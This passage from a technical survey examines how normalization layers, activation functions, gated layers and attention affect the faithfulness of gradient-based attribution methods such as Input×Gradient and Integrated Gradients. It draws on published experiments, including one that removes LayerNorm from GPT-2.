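where everything except $x$ is fixed. If $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the layer computes $2x - 4$. An input of 3 gives an output of 2, but its Input×Gradient score is 6, because the remaining −4 belongs to the bias. Constants like these probably explain why most of the batch-normalized classifiers that Grabska-Barwińska tested stopped working without their biases.

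A developer can merge a trained batch normalization layer into the convolution before it without changing the network's output for any image. The gradients with respect to the pixels also stay the same, so Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients give the same scores. Any benefit from removing batch normalization must therefore come from training without it, which leads to different weights and biases.

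Hesse and colleagues found the higher IDSDS scores described under bias terms in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks trained without normalization layers. The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50 variants after fine-tuning for the test. The last column gives their accuracy on images missing the patch whose removal hurts performance most.

| Network | Accuracy, intact images | Accuracy, worst patch missing |
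|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.92% | 53.97% |
| Without batch normalization | 75.14% | 49.34% |
| Without batch normalization or biases | 73.28% | 48.05% |

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the scores may be higher because removing batch normalization also removes many of the network's biases, or because normalization is itself harmful. A third possible explanation, based on the table, is that larger drops from a missing patch are easier for any attribution method to rank. The standard network loses 23 points when the worst patch is missing, and the other two lose 25 to 26, so they seem to depend somewhat more on single patches.

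The ResNet-50 comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the networks probably differ in more than batch normalization. For the version without it, Hesse and colleagues cite Fixup, a method for training deep residual networks without normalization by choosing their initial weights carefully. That network therefore probably started from different weights, and the rest of its training may have differed too. This objection applies less to the VGG-16 result, since VGG-16 predates batch normalization and was designed to train without it. Batch normalization probably makes attributions somewhat less faithful, but the size and cause of the effect are unclear.

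### Why LayerNorm makes scores cancel

A transformer represents each token as a vector of numbers. LayerNorm normalizes each vector separately:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that vector's entries, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm is the same except that it doesn't subtract the mean. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that batch normalization works less well in language models because the data differ between training and use. LayerNorm avoids that problem, but it computes a new divisor for every token, so the division can't be merged into a neighboring layer.

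Multiplying $x$ by a positive number multiplies the numerator and the divisor by the same amount. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the output stays the same, so LayerNorm is homogeneous of degree 0. The learned scale and shift come after the division and don't affect this. For any output $F$ that depends on $x$ only through the normalized vector, Euler's identity with $k = 0$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

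The Input×Gradient scores sum to zero however large the output is.

A two-number example shows what happens. Divide the vector $x = (3, 4)$ by its length, which is 5. The first output is $3/5 = 0.6$, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{x_2^2}{5^3} = 0.128, \qquad \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_2} = -\frac{x_1 x_2}{5^3} = -0.096$$

Multiplying by the inputs gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384. The negative score is reasonable, because raising $x_2$ lengthens the vector and so shrinks the first output. But the scores sum to zero, so they cannot be shares of 0.6.

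Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also works poorly here. For a homogeneous function of degree $k$, it equals Input×Gradient divided by $k$, which is undefined when $k = 0$. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the output is 0.6 almost everywhere and falls to zero only very close to the baseline, where $\epsilon$ matters. All the attribution comes from that short stretch, and a few hundred evenly spaced gradient computations will miss it or estimate its contribution badly.

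Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out the exact effect of $\epsilon$. If $R(x_i)$ is the Input×Gradient score of an input to the layer and $R(y_i)$ that of an output, then, leaving out the learned scale and shift,

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon + \sigma^2}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about one part in 100,000 of the credit gets through.

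In a complete transformer, the total attribution at the input is usually not zero, because skip connections carry each block's input around its normalization layer. However, the total doesn't have to match the output either. Ali and colleagues compared the two in a film review classifier and a handwritten digit classifier. The totals matched the outputs poorly in both, and for the digits they were almost anticorrelated.

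### Treating the divisor as a constant

The simplest remedy changes only the attribution method, not the model. Ali and colleagues treat the divisor from the forward pass as a constant when computing gradients, so LayerNorm behaves like trained batch normalization. In the example, the first output becomes $x_1 / 5$ with the 5 held fixed, so the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. The change takes one line of code to block the gradient through the divisor, and it adds no running time.

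This rule was tested alone and together with a similar rule that holds attention weights constant. For text, the test starts from a sequence of "unknown word" tokens and restores the original words from highest score to lowest. It averages the probability of the correct class along the way, and a higher average is better. For molecules and digits, the same test adds parts of a graph in the same order.

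| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Emotions in tweets | Molecules (BACE) | Digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm divisor constant | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Holding the divisor constant produced most of the gain on these four datasets, and it beat plain Input×Gradient on all nine datasets that Ali and colleagues tried. These results come from an insertion test, so the models saw unfamiliar inputs. But each comparison is between methods on the same model, and the constant divisor also did better on all nine datasets in a second test, which removed the lowest-scoring parts first.

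Layer-wise relevance propagation also needs a rule of this kind. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) lists normalization layers among the transformer components for which the method's original rules are not enough.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, found that a common library of image models includes normalization layers that are not covered by a rule applied to their parent class. If the rule misses even one layer, the scores for each token sum to exactly zero, and the program reports no error. When they extended an existing transformer method to five newer vision transformers without adding the missing rules, the totals either fell to zero deep in the network or became several times too large.

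The faulty heatmaps still did well on a localization test that checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, because a map that sums to zero still has a highest pixel. Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a check that stops the program if any normalization layer runs without the rule. They also had to hold the divisor constant when explaining cosine similarity, which has the same problem as LayerNorm because it divides each vector by its length before comparing the two.

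### What a constant divisor leaves out

Treating the divisor as constant hides any effect that a feature has by changing the divisor. In the example, setting $x_2$ to zero shortens the vector from 5 to 3 and raises the first output from 0.6 to 1, so the true effect of $x_2$ is −0.4. The rule gives $x_2$ a score of 0, while plain Input×Gradient gives a close estimate of −0.384. The rule correctly gives $x_1$ a score of 0.6, since removing $x_1$ lowers the output by that amount.

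GPT-2's last MLP layer (a block of ordinary neurons that follows attention) contains "confidence neurons", which change the model's confidence mainly by changing the divisor in the final LayerNorm. This scales all the logits up or down. The neurons have large weights, but their direct effect is to add about the same amount to every logit, which barely changes the probabilities. An attribution that holds the divisor constant would therefore miss most of their effect.

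Baroni and colleagues measured the size of this error for direct logit attribution, a standard way to explain language models. Each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model normalizes the total, $r$, and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get a logit for every possible next token. Direct logit attribution puts one component's output, $c$, through the same two steps, using the divisor already computed for the whole total:

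$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{fixed divisor}}(c) \, W_U$$

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this shortcut leaves the model's own output unchanged. It only approximates what would happen without the component. The direct effect is the drop in the logits when the component's output is subtracted and the divisor recomputed:

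$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r) \, W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r - c) \, W_U$$

Baroni and colleagues measured the direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct next token, and compared it with the estimate obtained by holding the normalization divisor constant. Across 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49 percent of the average direct effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. Holding the divisor constant can therefore give badly wrong estimates for individual components, even at a single layer.

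Direct effects also have a drawback, because they need not add up to the output. In the two-number example they are 0.6 and −0.4, which total 0.2. As long as the division remains, an attribution cannot both be complete and agree with single deletions.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues avoided this trade-off by replacing the divisor in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, the average standard deviation across tokens at the time of the replacement. The layer still subtracts the mean and applies its learned scale and shift, but all of its steps are now linear.

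Replacing every divisor at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They began with the LayerNorms that feed the MLP layers, working from the first layer to the last. They then replaced those that feed the attention queries and keys, those that feed the attention values, and finally the one before the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the first replacement came at step 20, the others followed two or three steps apart, and the last came at step 104 of 300. Each step used about half a million tokens. An extra penalty kept the standard deviation similar from token to token, so that one fixed divisor could work for all of them.

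The next table gives the loss on held-out text (lower is better). An increase of 0.025 means the model gives the correct token about 2.5 percent less probability on average. The control models had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The filtered Pile is a sample of the Pile, a large mixed text collection, with sequences removed if they contain tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

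| Model | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, no LayerNorm | Filtered Pile, original model | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, no LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss on OpenWebText by 0.014 to 0.067. On the filtered Pile, the loss was 0.025 to 0.096 higher than that of the original models, but fine-tuning itself caused part of this increase, and nearly all of it for GPT-2 Large. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap between the models without LayerNorm and the controls, which were fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small lasting benefit.

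Removing LayerNorm caused a more serious problem on the full Pile, where GPT-2 XL without it had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. The median loss was nearly the same (1.09 against 1.01), and three of about 10,000 sequences caused the increase in the average. They contained characters or combinations missing from the fine-tuning data, such as a tab after a line break, and the loss on a single token reached as much as 5 million. LayerNorm probably prevents such failures by limiting the size of the vector that produces the logits. With a fixed divisor, an unfamiliar input can make the logits enormous. A developer would need to solve this before deploying such a model, even though its average loss on ordinary text looks good.

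The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Replacing the outputs of the three main confidence neurons with their average values increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. This fits the account of how these neurons work, but Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the neurons' effect explains only part of the overconfidence.

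Removing LayerNorm also disrupted the constants that language models learn to produce (see the section on bias terms). In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 at one early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The extra penalty encouraged this change, but it also appeared in runs without the penalty. The first token still drew a lot of attention. The share of heads giving it at least 30 percent of their attention fell only from 55 to 45 percent.

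### Effects on attribution in GPT-2

With the final divisor fixed, the error of direct logit attribution in GPT-2 Small fell from 49 percent to zero. Fine-tuning does not explain the improvement, since the fine-tuned control had an error of 58 percent. The error is zero because the last step is now linear, so subtracting a component lowers each logit by exactly that component's contribution. The attributions are therefore complete and also match the effects of single deletions. This holds only for a component's direct effect on the logits. An attention head can also change what later layers compute, which direct logit attribution does not measure.

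Attribution patching does try to include effects on later layers. It approximates activation patching, which uses two similar prompts, a clean one that the model answers correctly and a corrupted one that it usually gets wrong. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, replaces one internal activation with its value from the clean prompt, and measures how far the answer moves toward the correct one. This requires a separate run for every activation tested. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

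$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f(x_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $f$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. Like Input×Gradient, the estimate multiplies a gradient by a difference, so it can fail when the gradient changes between the two activations.

Many researchers blamed LayerNorm for much of the error in attribution patching. LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input vector, so its gradient along that vector's direction is zero. If a patch moves the activation in that direction, the estimated effect is close to zero. Neel Nanda, who introduced the method, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason.

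Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm makes attribution patching more accurate, using 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to choose the right name to complete a sentence. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to work poorly. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, which changed by an average of −0.026 across the layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that the error probably comes from the model's other nonlinear parts. The test covered one small model, one task and one place in the network, so LayerNorm could still matter elsewhere.

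### Transformers without normalization

Some researchers have trained transformers without normalization from the start. Baroni and colleagues mention a small language model that Noa Nabeshima trained this way in 2024, but they expect the approach to work only at small sizes. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed a more general replacement called Dynamic Tanh. It applies $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each number separately, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the curve flattens.

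When $\tanh(\alpha x)$ replaces normalization, each output depends only on its own input, so one feature can no longer shrink another by increasing a shared divisor. The function is also not homogeneous of degree 0, so the Input×Gradient scores don't cancel. However, tanh flattens out for large inputs, which makes these scores too small. When $\alpha x = 0.1$, the output is 0.0997 and the score is 0.0990. When $\alpha x = 3$, the output is 0.995 but the score is only 0.03. For this layer alone, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the full output in both cases.

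Dynamic Tanh therefore replaces the cancellation with a milder problem, mainly for large values. Baroni and colleagues preferred a fixed divisor because Dynamic Tanh is still nonlinear. If it came just before the logits, subtracting one component could change how much the others contribute, and direct logit attribution would again be only approximate.

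## Activation functions, gates and attention

An activation function is the nonlinear step that a neuron applies to its weighted sum. ReLU is two straight lines that meet at a kink. Newer networks use smooth curves such as GELU and SiLU, and most large language models also multiply signals in gated layers and in attention. Smoother activations make attributions more stable, but not necessarily more faithful. Multiplication makes Input×Gradient count the same contribution more than once. Changing how the attribution is computed removes much of that error, which weakens the case for redesigning the network. Few experiments have tested whether the activation function itself matters.

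### Curvature and how far an attribution can move

The gradient of a ReLU network stays constant until the input crosses a kink, where it jumps. A deep network has a great many kinks, so a barely visible change to a photograph can alter the heatmap while the prediction stays the same. Softplus rounds off the kink:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

The softplus function with parameter $\beta$ has a slope that never exceeds 1 and a second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, that never exceeds $\beta/4$. As $\beta$ grows, the curve approaches ReLU and its bend at zero sharpens without limit.

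Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, used this to limit how far an attribution can move. They measure a network's curvature by the norm of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output $g$ with respect to the inputs. If that norm never exceeds $H^*$, then moving the input from $x$ to $x'$ along a path of length $\ell$ changes the gradient by at most

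$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x')\| \le H^* \ell$$

The Hessian depends in turn on the weights and the activation function. For a fully connected Softplus network with $L$ layers and weight matrices $W^{(l)}$, the bound is

$$\|H\| \le \frac{\beta}{4} \sum_{m=1}^{L} \left( \prod_{l=1}^{m} \|W^{(l)}\|^2 \prod_{l=m+1}^{L} \|W^{(l)}\| \right)$$

For two layers whose weight matrices both have norm 2, with $\beta = 10$, the sum is 8 + 16 = 24 and the bound is 60. Halving $\beta$ lowers the bound to 30, while halving the weights instead lowers it to 5. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, should therefore also help. For ReLU this bound is infinite, but Dombrowski and colleagues proved another that depends only on the weights and the number of kinks the path crosses.

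They tested the idea on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the pixel range and correlated the gradient maps computed with and without the noise.

| Activation | Weight decay | Curvature penalty | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | none | 85.75% | 0.32 |
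| Softplus, β = 10 | none | none | 85.61% | 0.34 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | none | none | 85.60% | 0.61 |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | none | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.0005 | none | 86.80% | 0.63 |
| ReLU | 0.005 | none | 86.10% | 0.62 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | none | 0.000001 | 85.74% | 0.73 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | none | 0.001 | 82.40% | 0.94 |

Without weight decay, switching from ReLU to a gentle Softplus nearly doubles the correlation and barely lowers accuracy. With moderate weight decay, which the best networks need, the same switch lowers accuracy by almost two points. The curvature penalty, an extra training term that discourages a large Hessian, raises the correlation more than either Softplus or weight decay. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so Dombrowski and colleagues estimate its norm from random directions.

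Combining all three measures also raised the correlation for other attribution methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which was already stable.

$\beta$ alone doesn't determine how smooth a Softplus network is, because rescaling the weights and biases can turn any such network into one with a different $\beta$ and exactly the same outputs. Dombrowski and colleagues checked that training doesn't undo the smoothing by rescaling the weights. The networks they trained with different values of $\beta$ ended up with weights of similar size.

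### Low-curvature networks

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) measures curvature by dividing the norm of the Hessian by the norm of the gradient, because scaling down a function's output shrinks the Hessian norm without making the function more linear. Multiplying this normalized curvature by the size of a small input change gives roughly the largest relative change in the gradient that the input change can cause.

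They also repaired a defect of Softplus. At an input of zero it outputs $\ln 2 / \beta$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks, and stacking many layers makes matters worse. Their centered Softplus subtracts that constant:

$$s_0(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(\frac{1 + e^{\beta x}}{2}\right)$$

The activation function outputs zero at zero, approaches ReLU for large $\beta$ and becomes the straight line $x/2$ as $\beta$ goes to zero. Each layer learns its own $\beta$, and a penalty discourages large values, so the network has curvature only where it helps. The design also limits how much each linear and batch normalization layer can amplify its input.

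The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The gradient penalty discourages large gradients during training.

| Network | Normalized curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 270.9 | 77.42% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70.4 | 77.44% | 100 |
| Low-curvature design | 69.5 | 77.30% | 160 |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 25.3 | 77.29% | 350 |
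| Adversarial training | 63.8 | 76.96% | 500 |

A change of length 0.001 could thus shift the gradient by about 27 percent in the standard network and 2.5 percent in the flattest one. Srinivas and colleagues measured a similar improvement, about tenfold, when they added noise to the images. The loss of accuracy is negligible. But plain Softplus with weight decay reaches the same curvature as the full low-curvature design and trains faster, so the more elaborate architecture helps only when combined with the gradient penalty. The method does not cover self-attention, so these results don't directly apply to transformers.

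### Stability without faithfulness

These experiments measured how much the maps changed, not whether they predicted the effect of removing pixels. The two are linked through curvature. By Taylor's theorem, using the gradient to predict the effect of a change of size $d$ gives an error of at most $\tfrac{1}{2} H^* d^2$, so lower curvature makes the gradient a better guide to small changes. Deleting a patch is a large change, however, and because the bound grows with $d^2$, it may be too loose to be useful there.

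Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, connect smoothness with faithfulness, but they define faithfulness unusually, by how closely an attribution method matches the plain gradient in graininess. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in how smooth the activation was. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a Softplus with $\beta = 0.9$ reduced the graininess of the gradient maps from 0.390 to 0.202 on their scale. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the difference in graininess from the plain gradient fell from 0.104 to 0.005.

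Mehrpanah and colleagues treat a smaller gap as greater faithfulness, so the plain gradient counts as perfectly faithful by definition. Yet the plain gradient assigns zero attribution to the input of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The experiment establishes a narrower but useful result, that methods that remove noise distort the gradient less in a smooth network because there is less noise to remove.

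### Products and gates

Multiplication causes a different kind of error, which smoothing does not cure. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient is (3, 2), so Input×Gradient gives (6, 6), which adds up to 12. Along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the gradient grows steadily from (0, 0) to (3, 2) and averages (1.5, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives (3, 3). (The function is homogeneous of degree 2, hence the factor of two.)

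The Input×Gradient scores of (6, 6) correctly match the effect of deleting each input alone, while Integrated Gradients matches the effect of deleting both together, as with the biased neuron described earlier.

Double counting is clearly an error when both factors depend on the same input, as they usually do in a transformer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query $4x$ multiplied by a key $5x$. At $x = 3$ the product is 12 × 15 = 180, and removing $x$ lowers it by 180, but Input×Gradient attributes 360 to $x$. If another feature added 300 to the same output, Input×Gradient would wrongly rank $x$ above it.

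The errors also compound with depth. Three squaring steps in a row compute $x^8$, for which Input×Gradient gives an attribution of eight times the output. A skip connection around those steps would get credit equal to its actual contribution. Paths through many products therefore get too much credit compared with paths that avoid them.

Gated layers contain exactly this kind of product. The most common one, SwiGLU, sends the same vector $x$ through two weight matrices, applies SiLU to one result and multiplies the two element by element:

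$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(Vx), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU is standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

SiLU multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1. GELU has the same form with a slightly different gate. The table compares the output of single units with their Input×Gradient scores. In the last two rows, both branches of the unit receive the same number. A bilinear unit is a gated unit without the SiLU.

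| Unit | Output at 3 | Score | Output at 1 | Score | Output at −2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 3.05 | 2.86 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| GELU | 3.00 | 3.04 | 0.84 | 1.08 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| SiLU | 2.86 | 3.26 | 0.73 | 0.93 | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Bilinear | 9.00 | 18.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| SwiGLU | 8.57 | 18.37 | 0.73 | 1.66 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

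Only ReLU's scores are correct for all inputs. GELU's and SiLU's scores are close for large positive inputs, where the gate is almost fully open, but have the wrong sign at −2. Softplus, which makes gradients stable, also breaks completeness, partly because it outputs 0.69 when its input is zero. The bilinear unit's scores are always off by a factor of two, while SwiGLU's are off by a factor that varies with the input, which makes them harder to correct.

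In theory, then, ReLU should be easiest to attribute, GELU and SiLU slightly harder, and gated units hardest.

### Correcting the gradients instead of the network

*LibraGrad* turns this analysis into a correction for vision transformers. Its completeness condition requires the full-gradient decomposition described under bias terms to hold, meaning that the inputs times their gradients plus the biases times their gradients equal the output. Sums and compositions of functions that meet this condition also meet it, so ordinary ReLU networks do too, even with skip connections.

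Transformers do not meet the condition. Multiplying two functions that meet it gives attributions that total $2f(x)$, and dividing one by the other gives attributions that total zero, whatever the output. LayerNorm behaves like division. The paper also proves that SiLU fails the condition.

The correction leaves the forward pass alone, so the model's outputs stay the same. Only the gradients change:

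- In a gated layer such as SwiGLU, each branch receives half of its usual gradient. For $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), this turns (6, 6) into (3, 3).
- In GELU and SiLU, the gate counts as a constant. SiLU at −2 then gets a score of −0.24, equal to its output.
- In attention, the attention weights count as constants, so credit flows only through the values that they multiply.
- In LayerNorm, the divisor counts as a constant.

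With all four changes, the average completeness error of the full gradient across seven large vision transformers fell from 11.0 to 0.0. This confirms only the algebra because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, a complete method passes a completeness test trivially. A method that gave one branch its whole gradient and the other none would also be complete, and would score the same product (6, 0).

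Deletion tests are more informative. *LibraGrad* removed image patches from the highest score downward and measured how quickly the predictions broke down. On this scale, random scores averaged 25.4 over the seven models. The correction raised Input×Gradient from 30.7 to 45.1 and FullGrad+ from 40.6 to 64.2. Integrated Gradients scored only 32.1. It should be complete in theory, but with 50 steps it missed the total by 6.2 on average, because LayerNorm concentrates so much of the change near the zero baseline. (As in most deletion tests, the damaged images were unfamiliar to the models.)

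The paper slightly overstates the improvement by calling it universal. On a set of medical X-rays, the correction lowered the deletion score of Input×Gradient from 25.5 to 21.6. On one large model, it lowered a Grad-CAM variant's agreement with object outlines from 60.3 to 46.7, although that test measures plausibility.

To find out which correction matters most, the researchers removed them one at a time from FullGrad+ on a model called EVA2-S.

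| Corrections in use | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except GELU and SiLU | 71.6 |
| All except the gated layers | 67.0 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 |
| All except LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| None | 48.0 |

Correcting the activation functions made almost no difference. The paper's explanation is that their gates are usually almost fully open or closed, where the error is small. Correcting products between branches made more difference, and correcting LayerNorm made the most. The corrections also interact. Correcting attention but not LayerNorm made the result worse (49.9 against 61.2). This evidence suggests that replacing GELU with ReLU would do very little to improve attribution.

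### Attention

Attention lets each token collect information from other tokens. The model multiplies the token's query by every token's key to get scores, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values. Attention therefore contains two products, and the softmax between them adds two further problems for attribution.

One problem for gradient-based attribution is saturation in the attention softmax. Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 10 and 0. The first gets a weight of 0.99995, and the softmax is so flat there that the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.0005 if the score falls to 0. The weight actually falls to 0.5. *AtP* (2024) found that gradient estimates miss important queries and keys for this reason. Its remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and to use the gradient only for the rest of the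 network.

The other problem arises even when the softmax isn't saturated. Edin and colleagues describe three tokens with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if one of the first two scores is suppressed, because the softmax moves that token's weight to the other, which has the same value. Only suppressing both scores changes the output. The gradient with respect to each score is therefore zero, and so is the effect of each single deletion, although the two tokens together produce the whole output. The researchers found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

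Their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This spreads the weights more evenly, so that tokens with different values enter the comparison and the gradient no longer vanishes. GIM also holds the LayerNorm divisor constant and halves the gradient at each product. On a benchmark for finding which connections in a language model produce a behavior, GIM's average score was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best variant of Integrated Gradients and 0.93 for the plain gradient estimate.

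Halving the gradient improved the method's score more than the new softmax rule did. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Edin and colleagues deleted the words the method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. The full method scored between 0.59 and 0.72 on five language models. Without the halving it scored between 0.09 and 0.47, whereas removing the softmax rule never changed the score by more than 0.06.

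*LibraGrad* holds attention weights constant, which is simple and complete but gives no credit to a word that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere. GIM can credit such a word, but its halving rule rests on a rough assumption. The rule is right when a component feeds both factors of a product equally. If the component feeds only one, as each input does in $x_1 x_2$, halving understates the effect of removing it. Which error is worse depends on whether the auditor wants to know only what information reached the answer or also why the model attended to it.

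*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares attribution methods by how well the attention heads and MLP layers they rank highest preserve a model's behavior. Its results suggest that these errors depend heavily on the task. Input×Gradient did about as well as Integrated Gradients on subject–verb agreement, but it scored 0.14 on each of four arithmetic tasks, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20. Products and saturated softmaxes could both produce such a gap, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

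### Experiments that change only the activation function

Few studies train the same network with different activation functions and then test whether its attributions are faithful. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) did so in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The table shows how two attribution methods scored on fidelity, a measure of faithfulness where higher is better.

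| Activation | Accuracy | Input×Gradient | FullGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | 78.5% | −0.005 | 0.029 |
| ReLU | 78.0% | −0.010 | 0.038 |
| GELU | 76.7% | −0.004 | 0.095 |
| Swish (SiLU) | 75.6% | −0.024 | 0.171 |
| ELU | 74.6% | −0.007 | 0.209 |
| Tanh | 68.5% | −0.006 | 0.107 |

FullGrad did worst on the ReLU and leaky ReLU networks (last column). Completeness would predict the opposite, because the full gradient adds up exactly to the output for these piecewise linear activations. Input×Gradient was useless on all six networks, so its column can't be used to test this prediction.

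Accuracy may explain part of the pattern. Except with tanh, FullGrad scored higher the less accurate the network was, and Hesse and colleagues saw a similar tendency in their benchmark. Kim and colleagues report no error bars, so chance may also contribute. Still, their results don't support the idea that ReLU makes attributions more faithful because it preserves completeness.

Two other comparisons give indirect evidence. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared vision transformers using ReLU with ones using GELU, and concluded that the transformer architecture did more than the activation function to keep the results of different gradient methods similar. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) replaced GELU with SiLU in the gated layers of small transformers and found nearly the same internal organization, but did not test attributions.

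### Bilinear layers

Instead of correcting for the gate, a developer can simplify it. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the nonlinearity:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Each output is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, collect the weights for one output in a symmetric matrix $Q$ and split it into its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

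$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2$$

For $x_1 x_2$, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the formula becomes $\tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$. At (2, 3) that is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. The decomposition is exact for every input and can be computed from the weights alone. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, keeping a few eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy, and many of these eigenvectors looked like recognizable strokes.

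The matrix $Q$ also shows which inputs act only in combination, which a list of input scores does not. A bilinear layer without biases is homogeneous of degree 2, so halving its gradient makes its scores add up to the output for every input. However, the decomposition covers only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row already involve products of four inputs, and a transformer also has attention and normalization, which the decomposition does not cover.

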